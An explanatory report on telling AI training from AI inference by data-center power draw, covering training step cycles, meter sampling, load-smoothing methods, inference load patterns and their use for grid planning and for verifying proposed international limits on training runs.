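# Telling AI inference from AI training by power use

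## What is being measured, and why?

Data centers do two broad kinds of AI work, training and inference. Training sets a model's weights, the billions of numbers that determine how the model responds to an input. Inference uses the finished model, for instance to answer a question typed into a chatbot. Both run on accelerators, chips such as graphics processing units (GPUs) that do arithmetic in bulk, and often the same chips can do either. But training and inference draw power in different patterns, and a few recent studies examine whether someone can tell from a power reading which one is running.

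### What the two kinds of work compute

In each step of training, the chips run a batch of examples through the model (the forward pass), measure how far the output is from its target, and work backwards to calculate how each weight contributed to the error (the backward pass, which produces gradients). Then they adjust every weight slightly to reduce the error. A large run repeats this for weeks or months. The backward pass takes about twice as much arithmetic as the forward pass, so training needs roughly three times the energy of inference for the same number of tokens, the word fragments that language models read and write. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) treats this as a basic constraint on anyone who wants to disguise training as inference. The ratio is per token, not per second, and a chip running inference can process more tokens in the same time,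 so the ratio doesn't imply that a training chip draws three times the power.

One chip would take far too long to train a large model. Meta used 16,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs for the largest version of Llama 3, according to the review *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (Mughees, Li and colleagues, 2026). In a run like that, each group of chips processes its own share of the batch, and at the end of each step all the groups pool their gradients so that every copy of the weights changes in the same way. In synchronous training, no chip begins the next step until all have finished the current one. Operators therefore connect training chips with very fast links. Because the chips work in step, the power a training run draws rises and falls rhythmically.

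Inference has no such meeting point, because the weights stay fixed and one user's request doesn't affect the next. A language model answers in two phases: prefill, when it reads the prompt, and decode, when it produces tokens one after another. A big model may need several chips to hold it, and those chips exchange data, though less than in training, as *Characterizing the Efficiency of Distributed Training* (2025) notes. But each group of chips works independently of the others, so an operator can keep copies of a model in a dozen cities and send each request to whichever copy is free.

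Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose using this difference by giving a cluster of, say, 128 chips fast internal links and a very slow connection to everything outside. The outside connection would be fast enough for the text going in and out of a chatbot but too slow for gradients. They also warn that developers are getting better at distributed training, in which several sites of perhaps 5,000 chips each share one large run. Keeping the chips close together makes training efficient, but training is possible without it.

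### Power, energy and what an average hides

Power is the rate at which equipment uses electricity, measured in watts. Energy is the total used over a period, measured in watt-hours. Scher and Thiergart estimate that 100,000 H100s draw about 130 megawatts, so running them for an hour would use about 130 megawatt-hours.

In a chip's own reports, utilization usually means the share of time the chip was busy with something. Engineers also use the word for the share of the chip's theoretical peak arithmetic rate that it achieves. By that measure, a chip that is busy all day can still be below 10 percent, because it spends most of its time waiting for data from memory.

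A meter's sampling rate and averaging window determine what it can show. The sampling rate is the number of readings it takes per second, in hertz (Hz). The averaging window is the length of time over which it averages power for each reading. Suppose a training run repeatedly draws 10 megawatts for 0.6 seconds while its chips compute, then 7 megawatts for 0.4 seconds while they exchange gradients. These proportions are close to those simulated in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026). A meter that takes ten readings a second, each averaged over a tenth of a second, records six readings of 10 megawatts and four of 7 in every cycle. A meter that averages over a full second records a constant 8.8 megawatts, just as it would for a steady load of 8.8 megawatts.

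Sampling faster does not fix this if each reading still averages the whole preceding second. A meter that reports ten times a second would still show 8.8 every time. A short averaging window does not help either if the readings are too infrequent. One instantaneous reading per second would catch the cycle at the same point each time and show a constant 10 or a constant 7. Real training steps vary in length, so the cycle never disappears this completely, but slow sampling and long averaging windows can still obscure it. For their method of detecting training, Kimpson and colleagues ask for at least two readings a second and a window of no more than half a second.

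### Where the readings come from

Electricity reaches a data center at its connection to the grid, then passes through transformers, backup power equipment, the power supplies in each rack and the voltage regulators beside each chip. Each stage adds to the power signal or subtracts from it. The usual measure of the energy overhead is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the energy that enters the facility divided by the energy that reaches the computing equipment. For a PUE between 1.1 and 1.2, Mughees and colleagues calculate that cooling and upstream losses take 9 to 17 percent of the facility's energy. Batteries along the way can also absorb fast swings in power. As a result, a meter at the grid connection and a sensor at the chip may produce quite different traces of the same work.

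The most detailed measurements come from a Rogowski coil, a loop that clips around a cable and senses changes in the current without cutting the wire. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) used one to take 10 million readings a second from a single Nvidia H200. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) took about 200,000 a second and recorded 23.4 hours. Kimpson's probe measures current rather than power, and only variations faster than about 34 Hz, so its raw signal does not include the steady level of the draw.

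| Vantage point | What it reads | Roughly how often | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip telemetry | Power, temperature, memory use and utilization, as the chip reports them | Once a second | The operator, through the software on the machine |
| Probe on a GPU's supply cable | Changes in the current into one GPU | 200,000 to 10 million times a second | Whoever installs it, given access to the hardware |
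| Rack or facility meter | Power entering a rack or a whole building, cooling included at the building level | About ten times a second, if chosen for this purpose | The operator, or an outside party that seals its own meter |
| Utility's meter | Energy delivered at the grid connection | Usually one total for each interval of minutes to an hour | The utility |
| Grid monitors | Voltage, current and frequency at points on the network | Tens of times a second | The utility or grid operator |
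| Remote sensing | Buildings, power lines, cooling equipment, surface heat | At each satellite pass | An imaging company or intelligence agency |

Taking fast readings of a single chip requires access to the building. Satellites can observe a site without anyone's permission, but Scher and Thiergart doubt that ordinary images can even distinguish an AI data center from another kind. Infrared images may at least show that a site is running. Grid monitors, unusually, are both fast and outside the operator's control. Mughees and colleagues describe a data-center load in Virginia that oscillated 14.7 to 14.8 times a second, which grid instruments called synchrophasors detected over several months. Following a swing that fast takes about 30 readings a second. However, a monitor at a substation may record the combined load of several customers.

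### Who wants to know

The most demanding use of this measurement would be checking compliance with international agreements that do not exist yet. Several groups have drafted agreements that would cap the size of training runs, measured in FLOP (the total number of arithmetic operations in a run), and leave most inference unrestricted. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares eight proposals and finds that four specify numerical thresholds, with outright bans starting anywhere from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup> FLOP.

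The lowest of those limits appears in a draft from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that regards superintelligent AI as a threat to human survival. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would prohibit new training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> FLOP, require approval and monitoring for those above 10<sup>22</sup>, and let people keep using existing models. Any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s would have to be in a monitored facility, where monitors would first check whether the chips are training new models or running existing ones. The draft targets training because controls on inference would be more invasive. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that inference would need controls too once somebody has trained a model that is dangerous to run, and that governments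 lacked the political will for such an agreement at the time of writing.

By the draft's estimate, 16 H100s take about a week to perform 10<sup>22</sup> operations, so a forbidden training run at the 10<sup>24</sup> limit would take 1,600 H100s about a week. At the 1.3 kilowatts per chip implied by Scher and Thiergart's figure, that run would draw about 2 megawatts, or 2 percent of the load of a 100-megawatt site. Spread over ten weeks, it would draw about 0.2 megawatts. A detector that works when training uses most of a building's power may therefore fail to detect a run of that size alongside a large inference service.

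Grid planners have a more immediate interest, and the operators they deal with are generally more cooperative. Planners can learn little from annual consumption about how a site will affect the surrounding network. Hour by hour, a training cluster resembles a large, constant industrial load, while inference load varies with user activity over the day and week. The two also differ in flexibility. Mughees and colleagues note that an operator generally cannot delay a request from someone waiting for an answer, whereas the abrupt drops in a training run come from its own software, and the facility can anticipate them. Planners need to know these patterns to judge how much generation, storage and transmission a site requires. They can usually ask the operator and use measurements to check the answer.

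Power data could also help analysts who want to know how much AI is running and what it is used for. Locating a data center doesn't show what it is used for, and counting public products misses the AI that companies and governments run for themselves. If power data could distinguish training from inference, outsiders could begin to estimate how much of a site's capacity goes to each.

### Why a verifier would bring its own sensor

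Unlike a planner, who can accept an operator's figures, a verifier (the outside party that checks compliance with an agreement) has to assume that the operator may lie. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper mostly by researchers at the think tank RAND, sets out what the verifier would have to establish once the operator has declared its work: that the declaration is accurate, that the declared work obeys the rules, that the declared data centers did no undeclared work, and that there are no hidden data centers.

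The proposal has six layers of verification, each meant to be capable of covering all four checks on its own. One relies on security features inside the AI chips. Two use separate devices: network taps, which copy data passing between chips, and analog sensors, which record physical quantities such as power. The remaining three rely on people, through whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence agencies. Power sensors are mainly useful for the third check. The verifier estimates how much computing the chips did in total, subtracts what the declared work should have needed, and looks for a remainder. Sensors cannot show that the declaration was accurate, so in the analog sensor layer the verifier would also re-run samples of the declared work on chips it trusts.

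A verifier can't simply rely on the power readings that the chips already produce, because they pass through software that the operator controls, and the operator could change them on the way. One remedy is for the chip to sign its readings with a secret key. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) explains how a verifier could then confirm that the readings came from that device. But a false reading can still carry a valid signature if the operator has extracted the key or tampered with the firmware that takes the measurement.

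Baker and colleagues consider this a serious risk with present hardware. They cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities found in 2024 across its own security technologies and AMD's. Engineers usually cannot repair a flaw in the silicon after manufacture, and replacing 4 million H100s at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. A clip-on sensor avoids much of this problem because its designers can keep it simple and put security ahead of speed, and inspectors can fit it to chips already in service.

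Inferring a chip's activity from outside always involves some margin of error. Getting the smallest margin might require a sensor on every chip, which would mean making and installing millions of them. One sensor per rack would be cheaper but less precise. The operator also has reason to distrust the sensors, since they could hide equipment for spying or sabotage. Baker and colleagues suggest that both sides vet a common design, keep the devices off the internet, and inspect the seals.

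They are less enthusiastic about using power to label work as training or inference. They treat it as a supplement to the six layers because the label is too coarse to fully complete any of the four checks. They wrote before the probe and facility-meter studies of 2026, but more accurate labels would not resolve this objection. Even the strict draft by Scher and colleagues allows small training runs, so under its terms, finding that a site is training would justify a closer look but would not prove a breach. The label is stronger evidence when an operator has declared that a site runs only inference, because any training would contradict the declaration. Kimpson and colleagues simulate a looser case, in which the declared load is mostly inference with a few small training and fine-tuning runs in the background, and the violation is a large training run that replaces the inference.

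Identifying the kind of work a chip is running is also a separate problem from measuring how much of it there is. An observer may be able to identify the kind from the pattern of power draw, even without knowing the model or the number of users. To measure the amount, the observer has to convert energy into operations or tokens, and there is no fixed conversion rate. Baker and colleagues report that chips achieve anywhere from under 1 percent to about 90 percent of their peak arithmetic, depending on the work, the hardware and the software. They expect that a power record might yield only a list of possible totals, with one if the chip was training and another if it was serving users. An observer who cannot identify the kind of work may therefore be unable to determine the amount.

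## What does a training run's power look like?

A training run's power rises and falls with every step, often about once a second, but the average barely changes from one hour to the next. The literature describes training both as a constant load, which is true over hours, and as a wildly fluctuating one, which is true over seconds.

### One step of training

In the forward pass, each accelerator mostly multiplies large matrices, which draws close to the most power the chip can sustain. Engineers call that limit thermal design power (TDP) because the cooling has to remove that much heat. The backward pass involves the same kind of arithmetic, so power stays high.

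Then the chips combine their gradients with an all-reduce, an operation that adds up the gradients from every chip and returns the total to each. An all-reduce moves a lot of data but needs little arithmetic, so the most power-hungry parts of the chip are almost unused. *Power Stabilization for AI Training Datacenters* (Choukse, Warrier and colleagues, 2025), a paper by engineers at Microsoft, OpenAI and Nvidia, reports that a chip's power can fall from near TDP to near idle at this point. When the total arrives, each chip updates its weights and starts on the next batch, and the power jumps back up.

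Software can shorten the low-power phase by sending some gradients while the chip is still computing others. Power falls only when the chip has nothing left to compute, so a run that overlaps communication and computation well has shorter and shallower dips. Choukse and colleagues say that most large runs still have a significant pause at the end of each step.

Because no chip can start the next step early, thousands of them pause together. Suppose 10,000 chips each vary by 300 watts. If their power rises and falls together, the total varies by 3 megawatts. If they varied independently, falls in some chips would offset most of the rises in others. The sum of independent fluctuations grows only with the square root of their number, so the total would typically vary by about 30 kilowatts, a hundredth as much.

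Even in synchronous training, chips do not all reach peak power at exactly the same time. Ardestani, Piga and colleagues (2026), in *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster*, describe a 150-megawatt Meta site with about 83,000 Nvidia GB200 chips, where the peaks on different chips and racks are milliseconds apart. These differences blur the edges of a power swing but are far too small to cancel one that lasts a good part of a second. When they lowered the power limit of a single machine in a training job, the rest of the job drew less power too, because the other chips had to wait for the slowed machine.

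### How deep and how regular is the swing?

Ko and Zhu (2025), in *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, turned this cycle into a simple mathematical model so that they could simulate its effect on power grids. Each run has a base frequency *f* somewhere between 0.5 and 1.5 Hz. The length of an individual step is

*T* = 1 / (*f* × (1 + *ξ*))

where *ξ* is a new random number for each step, with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of 0.1. At a base frequency of 1 Hz, most steps therefore last roughly 0.9 to 1.1 seconds. The high-power phase fills 55 to 80 percent of each step. Power in the low phase is 30 percent lower on average, with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, and both phases have some faster random variation on top.

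The example run in the previous section, which alternated between 10 and 7 megawatts, fits this model. Its average was 8.8 megawatts, but it could range from 8.65 to 9.4 depending on how much of each step is spent computing. Ko and Zhu use different values for fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset. The cycle is slower, at 0.3 to 0.7 Hz, and the high phase fills 70 to 90 percent of it, but power drops by 80 percent between high phases. A small fine-tuning job can therefore have much deeper dips, relative to its size, than a large training run.

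Ko and Zhu took their model's frequency range from grid-monitoring reports that link AI data centers to oscillations near 1 Hz, and its phase lengths from profiles of working GPUs. They had no measurements from a large facility to fit the model to. They checked its output against published traces only for general resemblance, but they report that researchers at Amazon Web Services and Meta reviewed it and found it consistent with their experience. Kimpson and colleagues built their simulated data center on the same model, so their detection results depend partly on its frequency range and phase lengths.

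The 30 percent drop is the number most open to question. *EasyRider* (Jensen, Wilkins and colleagues, 2026), a paper on a Stanford design for smoothing a rack's power, gives a near-instant drop of 80 percent for an H100. Mughees and colleagues describe whole facilities falling toward an idle level of 20 to 25 percent of full power when the chips synchronize or save their work. The figures may differ partly because some describe the deepest dips and others typical ones, and partly because some runs overlap computing with communication better than others. For a study of detection, 30 percent is the more cautious assumption, since a shallow swing is harder to find than a deep one.

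The best public evidence from a large cluster is a power trace that Choukse and colleagues recorded from a production training job on racks of eight-GPU DGX H100 servers. Most of the variation is between 0.2 and 3 Hz (one cycle every five seconds to three cycles a second). Jensen and colleagues later used a normalized version of the trace, with no megawatt scale, to test their own equipment. They found that the largest dips came about 22 seconds apart. The dips could be the ends of very long training steps with faster variation inside them, or some slower periodic pause. Jensen and colleagues also describe 50,000 GPUs swinging between 35 and 7 megawatts, but this example is illustrative rather than measured.

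Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) describes large step changes in power every few seconds, which is slower than Ko and Zhu's range. Choukse and colleagues put the interval at anywhere from under a second to tens of seconds, depending on the size of the job. So 1 Hz is a reasonable central guess for the frequency of these changes, but a real run could be well outside the range Ko and Zhu simulate.

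### From minutes to weeks

The cadence also drifts over longer periods. Ko and Zhu's model does not produce this drift, because it gives each step a new random length around a constant average. Kimpson and colleagues added a slow drift after looking at studies of production clusters, where a slow component often held back a job for its entire duration. Overheating GPUs, congested network links and overloaded CPUs cut throughput by tens of percent for periods ranging from tens of seconds to hours. Temperature changes over the day shifted throughput by another 1 to 2 percent.

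Even the last of these effects is large enough to measure. At a cadence of 1 Hz, a change of 1 to 2 percent moves the spectral line (the narrow peak the cycle produces in the power record's frequency spectrum) by 0.01 to 0.02 Hz. A five-minute record can separate frequencies about 0.003 Hz apart, so the line would be in a noticeably different place in the afternoon than in the early morning. This is a problem for any detector tuned to a fixed frequency.

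Training also pauses when operators save a checkpoint, a copy of the model and the state of its training. They do this regularly so that a failure does not erase weeks of work. Uptime Institute says that power falls steeply during these saves and rises steeply again tens of seconds later. Failures also make power drop, but at unpredictable times. One broken machine can halt a synchronous job, leaving the other chips nearly idle until the operator replaces the machine and restarts from the last checkpoint. Li, Mughees and colleagues (2024), in *The Unseen AI Disruptions for Power Grids*, note that training of the largest version of Llama 3 shut down unexpectedly several times in 54 days.

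Longer averages hide most of this variation. In the example run, a one-minute average covers about 60 steps, so it stays very close to 8.8 megawatts. If a checkpoint holds the power at 2.5 megawatts for 30 seconds within one minute, the average for that minute falls to about 5.7 megawatts, but the average for the hour falls by only 0.05 megawatts, or 0.6 percent. Checkpoints every ten minutes would lower the hourly average by 3 or 4 percent, but they wouldn't make it vary from hour to hour.

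So training is a roughly constant load if the readings are hourly averages and the job keeps running. One-minute averages are usually steady too, except during checkpoints and failures, but averages over a tenth of a second are not. Li and colleagues give a peak-to-average ratio close to 1 for long training jobs, compared with 1.5 to 2.0 for conventional data centers. The example run has a ratio of 1.14 on a fast meter and almost exactly 1 on an hourly one.

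*Empirical Measurements of AI Training Power Demand on a GPU-Accelerated Node* (Latif, Newkirk and colleagues, 2024) reports the power draw, at the one-minute scale, of a single server with eight H100 GPUs at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. For eight hours the server fine-tuned a model built on the 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2. Its median draw was 7.92 kilowatts and its highest reading was 8.42, so it stayed near its peak for most of the run. The manufacturer rates the server at 10.2 kilowatts, but even a stress test that loaded the GPUs and CPUs together reached only 8.48. An analyst who multiplied the number of such servers by their rated power would overestimate the load by at least a fifth.

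The same server drew much less when it trained an image classifier. With small batches, its median draw was 4.68 kilowatts and the GPUs were busy only 36 percent of the time. With batches eight times larger, the median rose to 6.26 kilowatts, but the job finished in about a fifth of the time and used a quarter of the energy. A high, steady draw is typical of well-tuned training on large models, but not all training has it.

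Readings a minute apart can't show the step cycle, and a single server might not have much of one, because its chips exchange gradients over very fast internal links. Operators' logs can hide the cycle even in a large cluster. At Meta's site, each rack's power supply measures power every tenth of a second and applies a one-second running average, and the monitoring system logs the result only every few seconds. Training could easily appear to draw constant power in those logs.

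A meter for the whole building also measures cooling, which uses more power in hot weather. Meta plans for about a tenth of the power at each main switchboard to go to cooling and other mechanical equipment, and Ardestani and colleagues show that summer peaks can briefly exceed the plan. Even if the chips drew constant power for months, the building's load would vary with the seasons, and probably a little between day and night.

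### Why operators smooth the load

Grid equipment has natural frequencies, and a load that swings at one of them can set off far larger oscillations than it otherwise would. Choukse and colleagues list three frequency ranges to avoid. Below about 1 Hz, whole regions of a grid can oscillate against each other over long transmission lines. Between 1 and 2.5 Hz, neighboring generators can do the same. From about 7 Hz to above 100 Hz, the shafts of steam turbines can twist back and forth until the metal fatigues. They cite an incident in January 2019, when a faulty generating unit in Florida caused oscillations of about 200 megawatts that stopped only after operators took the unit out of service. The power draw of a large synchronous training job could swing by more than 200 megawatts.

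Generators also need time to respond to a change in demand, from one to 90 minutes according to NVIDIA. Utilities may therefore limit how quickly a site's load can rise or fall in megawatts per second, how much it can vary over short periods, and how much of that variation can be at sensitive frequencies. An operator can meet these limits by smoothing the load at several points between the chip and the grid.

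The simplest way to smooth the power swings is filler computation, which gives the chips pointless work whenever they would otherwise go idle. Choukse and colleagues built one such system, Firefly, which monitors each GPU's activity and starts multiplying matrices when the activity drops. To smooth swings as fast as 20 Hz, the filler has to react within 50 milliseconds, but Nvidia's most reliable power counters update only every 100 milliseconds. Firefly therefore reads GPU activity every millisecond, which takes up a considerable share of the server's CPU capacity. It slows training by less than 5 percent, but the filler and the training job share access to the GPU in a way that lets a crash in one crash the other.

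Meta avoided the need for fast monitoring by leaving its filler on all the time. The program works entirely in the chip's registers, its smallest and fastest memory, so it takes no other memory away from training. It also times its own instructions and yields the chip's arithmetic units when they slow down, which is a sign that the training job needs the same units. The filler can draw up to about 800 watts per chip, on chips that Meta limits to 1,020 watts, and it slows training by less than 3 percent. Ardestani and colleagues tried it on a training cluster that spanned a whole region of Meta's infrastructure and report that the pulses from training disappeared.

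The main cost of filler is electricity. If filler raised the low phase of the example run from 7 to 10 megawatts, average power would rise from 8.8 to 10 megawatts, or about 14 percent, with no additional training.

**Limits inside the chip.** Nvidia built a similar function into the GB200. An operator can set how quickly the chip's power may rise or fall, a minimum power level it must hold during a job, and a delay before it ramps down when the work ends. The ramp limits spread the start and end of a job over a longer time, and the minimum level makes the dips within each step shallower. Because the chip's own power controller applies these settings, it reacts quickly enough to smooth the fast swings as well as the slow ones.

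In a simulation, Choukse and colleagues applied a floor of 90 percent of TDP to their production trace and found that it raised energy use by 10.5 percent. This is the highest floor the GB200 allows. The chip can still exceed its TDP by 10 percent for a few tens of milliseconds, so its power can vary by a fifth of TDP even at this floor. If a utility allowed a 100-megawatt job to vary by only 10 megawatts, the feature would not be enough by itself. The feature also wears out with use, and the chip tracks how much of the feature's lifetime remains.

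**Storage in the rack.** Storage can fill the dips without wasting much energy, because it charges when the chips draw less and discharges when they draw more, but its size limits what it can smooth. Nvidia's GB300 racks have capacitors in their power supplies, which Jensen and colleagues say can cover changes lasting up to 60 milliseconds. That helps with the fastest swings, but the low phase in the example run lasts 400 milliseconds, so most of that dip would still show in the rack's power draw.

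In the Stanford design, capacitors and inductors filter out power swings faster than about 4 Hz, and a battery smooths slower swings that still repeat more often than about once a minute. Sensors and circuits control the battery directly, because software that relies on rack monitoring could take up to a second to detect a change. By the design's own equations, a 3-megawatt swing once a second would shrink to less than 0.1 megawatts on the grid side.

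Jensen and colleagues tested only one 10-kilowatt prototype, which handles less than a tenth of the power a modern AI rack draws. They tested it on the normalized production trace and on measurements from an old two-GPU server, not in a working data center. In the server test, it used 19 percent less energy than filler computation. The parts cost about $3,500, or 35 cents per watt, and at that rate they would add about 1 percent to the price of a GB200 rack. The battery uses less than 1 percent of its capacity in normal operation, and a simulation of its aging suggests it would last about ten years with deep, frequent power swings and much longer with mild ones.

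Choukse and colleagues also favor storage in the rack, but only for the dips within the run. They recommend using the chip's ramp limits for the start and end, because a battery or capacitor bank large enough to cover them for a huge job would be expensive and would rarely use its full capacity.

**Site batteries.** A large battery near the grid connection can absorb slower changes in the whole site's load, such as those from a checkpoint or the end of a job. In an ordinary data center, a central battery can be smaller than many local ones combined, because different machines peak at different times. Synchronous training removes most of that advantage. Jensen and colleagues add that the operator has to pay for the full capacity up front, that equipment inside the building still has to withstand the swings, and that a single failure would expose the grid to all the swings at once. In their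 comparison, site batteries don't reduce the fastest swings.

The choice of method also determines where someone could still measure the cycle. Based on where each one acts, a swing about once a second would look roughly like this:

| Method | On a GPU's supply cable | Where power enters the rack | At the grid connection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filler computation | Mostly gone | Mostly gone | Mostly gone |
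| Power floor in the chip | Shallower | Shallower | Shallower |
| Capacitors in the rack's power supplies | Unchanged | Softer edges, but still present | Softer edges, but still present |
| Battery at the rack | Unchanged | Mostly gone upstream of the battery | Mostly gone |
| Site battery | Unchanged | Unchanged | Depends on how fast the battery responds |

It is hard to tell how many sites use these methods. Meta has run its filler on a real cluster, and every GB200 has the built-in controls, although an operator has to turn them on. In *Power stabilization for AI training datacenters*, a Microsoft employee who posts as BrijeshW (2025) writes that the company had to stabilize its load on the utility to run its largest supercomputers, which suggests that Microsoft uses such methods routinely. The batteries that Jensen and colleagues propose exist only as a prototype. The sites that run the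 largest training jobs have the most reason to smooth their power. If a facility meter at such a site shows no step cycle, the operator may be running something other than training, or may be smoothing a training run's power to comply with the utility's limits.

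## What does inference power look like?

A single inference server's power can vary as widely as a training server's. But it varies with the arrival of requests, which reach different servers at different times, so most of the variation cancels out across a large site. The site's total power mainly rises and falls slowly over the day.

### One request

In prefill, the whole prompt is available at the start, so the chip can process its tokens in parallel. This takes the same kind of large matrix multiplication as the forward pass in training and draws about as much power. In decode, each token depends on the one before it, so the chip has to produce them in sequence. For every token, it reads the model's weights from memory, along with the KV cache, which stores intermediate results so that the chip doesn't have to reprocess the earlier text. The chip does little arithmetic on the data it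 reads, so its arithmetic units are idle much of the time and it draws less power.

*POLCA* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2023) recorded both phases on a Microsoft server with eight Nvidia A100 GPUs. The researchers gave each of four language models the same prompt three times in a row and measured power every tenth of a second. Every request began with a spike, often above the chip's TDP and generally shorter than a second. Power then settled at a lower, steadier level for the rest of the answer. Longer prompts made the spike much higher but hardly changed the average. Longer answers only extended the low phase. The published version, *Characterizing Power Management Opportunities for LLMs in the Cloud* (Patel, Choukse and colleagues, 2024), adds a fifth model, Llama 2, which shows the same two phases.

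*From Servers to Sites* (Wilkins, Kazhamiaka and Rajagopal, 2026) puts power draw at 80 to 90 percent of TDP during prefill and 40 to 60 percent during decode. An H100 has a TDP of 700 watts, so its power draw would drop from about 600 watts to about 350 as the answer begins.

### Many requests at once

A chip that handled one request at a time would have to read all of the model's weights for each token it produced. Serving software therefore groups requests into batches, so the chip reads the weights once to produce the next token of every answer in the batch. With continuous batching, a new request can join as soon as there is room, without waiting for the others to finish. The chip may then process one user's prompt while it is partway through dozens of other answers, and its power depends on the mix of prompt processing and token generation.

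Wilkins and colleagues measured inference power on A100 and H100 servers four times a second. When an H100 server received one request every four seconds on average, power rose when a request arrived and fell when the answer ended. At moderate load the answers overlapped, and power moved among several intermediate levels. At high load the GPUs stayed near maximum power, except for dips when the queue emptied. Inference power has no fixed period like that of training iterations, because its timing depends on when users send requests and how long the answers are. Mughees and colleagues note that even the energy for one request is unknown until the model finishes the answer.

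Wilkins and colleagues then built a model that predicts a server's power from the number of active requests and the change in that number since the last reading. For most setups with dense AI models, which use all their weights for every token, the predicted total energy was typically within 5 percent of the measured value. For two mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only part of the network, the error was about 11 percent, and the predicted power followed measured fluctuations less closely. The timing of requests therefore explains most of a server's power use, but the AI model's design also matters.

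Some operators run prefill and decode on separate machines. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes one such deployment on 12 servers with eight H100s each. The prefill chips draw high power whenever they have prompts to process, while the decode chips draw less. An operator can also cap the power of each decode chip, as *Phase-Decoupled, Model-Calibrated Power Control for Disaggregated LLM Serving* (2026) proposes. Because each chip handles only prefill or decode, a probe on a single chip would record only half of the usual pattern, but the site's meter would still measure both halves together.

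### Adding up the servers

The square-root rule for independent chips also applies to whole servers. If 10,000 servers each swing by 3 kilowatts, the site's power draw swings by 30 megawatts when they move in step, but typically by only about 0.3 megawatts when they move independently.

Real servers fall somewhere between these extremes. If *s* is the typical swing of one server, *N* is the number of servers, and *r* is the correlation between any two of them (0 if they are independent, 1 if they move together), then

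combined swing = *s* × √(*N* × (1 + (*N* − 1) × *r*))

With a correlation of 0.01 between servers, the total power of the 10,000 servers would typically swing by about 3 megawatts, ten times as much as if they were independent. A weak common influence that is hard to detect in any pair of servers can therefore cause most of the variation in total power.

The most obvious influence shared by inference servers is the time of day. Wilkins and colleagues simulated a site with 240 servers, each with eight A100s, using a day of requests from a Microsoft coding service. They gave each server a different random time offset so that the requests would not arrive together. The standard deviation of power was 58 percent of the average for one server and 13 percent for the whole site. If the servers were fully independent, the square-root rule would give less than 4 percent for the site. Much of the difference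 is probably due to the daily cycle, which averaging across servers does not remove. Wilkins and colleagues warn that requests in production are more strongly correlated than in their simulation, so a real site's power could vary more.

### Training and inference at a cloud provider

Patel and colleagues provide the best early side-by-side evidence. They compared production training and inference clusters at a large cloud provider, presumably Microsoft's Azure, where most of them worked. They give each figure as a percentage of provisioned power, the amount the data center sets aside for the cluster.

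| | Training | Inference |
|---|---|---|
| Highest draw | 97% | 79% |
| Largest change within 2 seconds | 37.5% | 9% |
| Largest change within 5 seconds | Not reported | 9.1% |
| Largest change within 40 seconds | Not reported | 11.8% |
| Pattern over time | Coordinated swings every few seconds | Daily cycle with small short-term variations |

The inference figures barely grow as the interval gets longer. Over 40 seconds, the largest change was only about a third bigger than over 2 seconds. This is what one would expect if a cluster's power varied randomly around a slowly moving level, rarely going far in one direction within a minute.

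The training cluster also came within 3 percent of its power limit, while the inference cluster never came within 20 percent, even though individual inference servers had spikes as high as those in training. Patel and colleagues attribute this to timing, because GPUs that serve the same request spike together during prefill, but separate copies of the model receive their requests at different times. The 2023 preprint says that training leaves about 10 percent of provisioned power unused, but its own table shows a 97 percent peak, and the published version gives 3 percent.

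A meter at a large site would probably record an even bigger contrast. The measurements cover rows of racks, and a row in the paper's study has 40 servers. If the production rows were a similar size, averaging across their servers would have reduced the random variation by a factor of only about six. Averaging across thousands of servers would reduce it much further, whereas a training job that filled the site would keep its full swing. The instruments may also have missed some of the training swing, because they reported power every two seconds and many training steps are shorter than that.

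These are single extreme values, and the papers don't report how often such changes occurred. The largest training change could have come from a job stopping or restarting rather than from ordinary training steps. Patel and colleagues also measured only an interactive service, where users expect a quick reply, on hardware from several generations ago. The table is good evidence that the two kinds of cluster behaved differently in 2023, but it is a poor basis for choosing a detection threshold today.

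### From one server to a site's daily cycle

The National Laboratory of the Rockies (NLR), a US Department of Energy laboratory, has published newer measurements and a model of a whole facility. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues ran a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a server with four H100s. They recorded GPU and CPU power ten times a second from the chips' own counters. The idle server drew about 420 watts. Under a steady stream of prompts, its power leveled off near 2.8 kilowatts once the rate reached 25 prompts a second, with occasional sudden drops. The traces are public in *Dataset of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), so other researchers can use them to test their detectors.

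Vercellino and colleagues then simulated a year at an inference site with 284 such servers and a rated power of 1 megawatt, not counting cooling. They took the daily and weekly patterns of requests from Azure and the seasonal pattern from their own supercomputer's job log. Power rose after 9 a.m., fell after 10 p.m. and was lower on weekends. They ran the simulation at four levels of demand.

| Average share of servers in use | Average power (MW) | Highest power (MW) | Peak-to-average ratio |
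|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.26 | 0.46 | 1.79 |
| 40% | 0.39 | 0.80 | 2.04 |
| 60% | 0.53 | 0.80 | 1.52 |
| 80% | 0.66 | 0.80 | 1.21 |

The average power follows almost exactly from the measurements of one server. If a share *u* of the servers are busy at 2.8 kilowatts and the rest idle at 0.42, then

site power = 284 × (0.42 + 2.38 × *u*) kilowatts

which gives 0.25, 0.39, 0.52 and 0.66 megawatts for the four cases. The highest possible value is 0.80 megawatts, which the site reached in every case except the least busy one. That limit also explains why the busiest site had the flattest load. Its power could not rise any further at peak hours, and it failed to serve about 15 percent of its requests. An operator that wanted to avoid this would keep more servers in reserve, and its site would have a more pronounced daily cycle.

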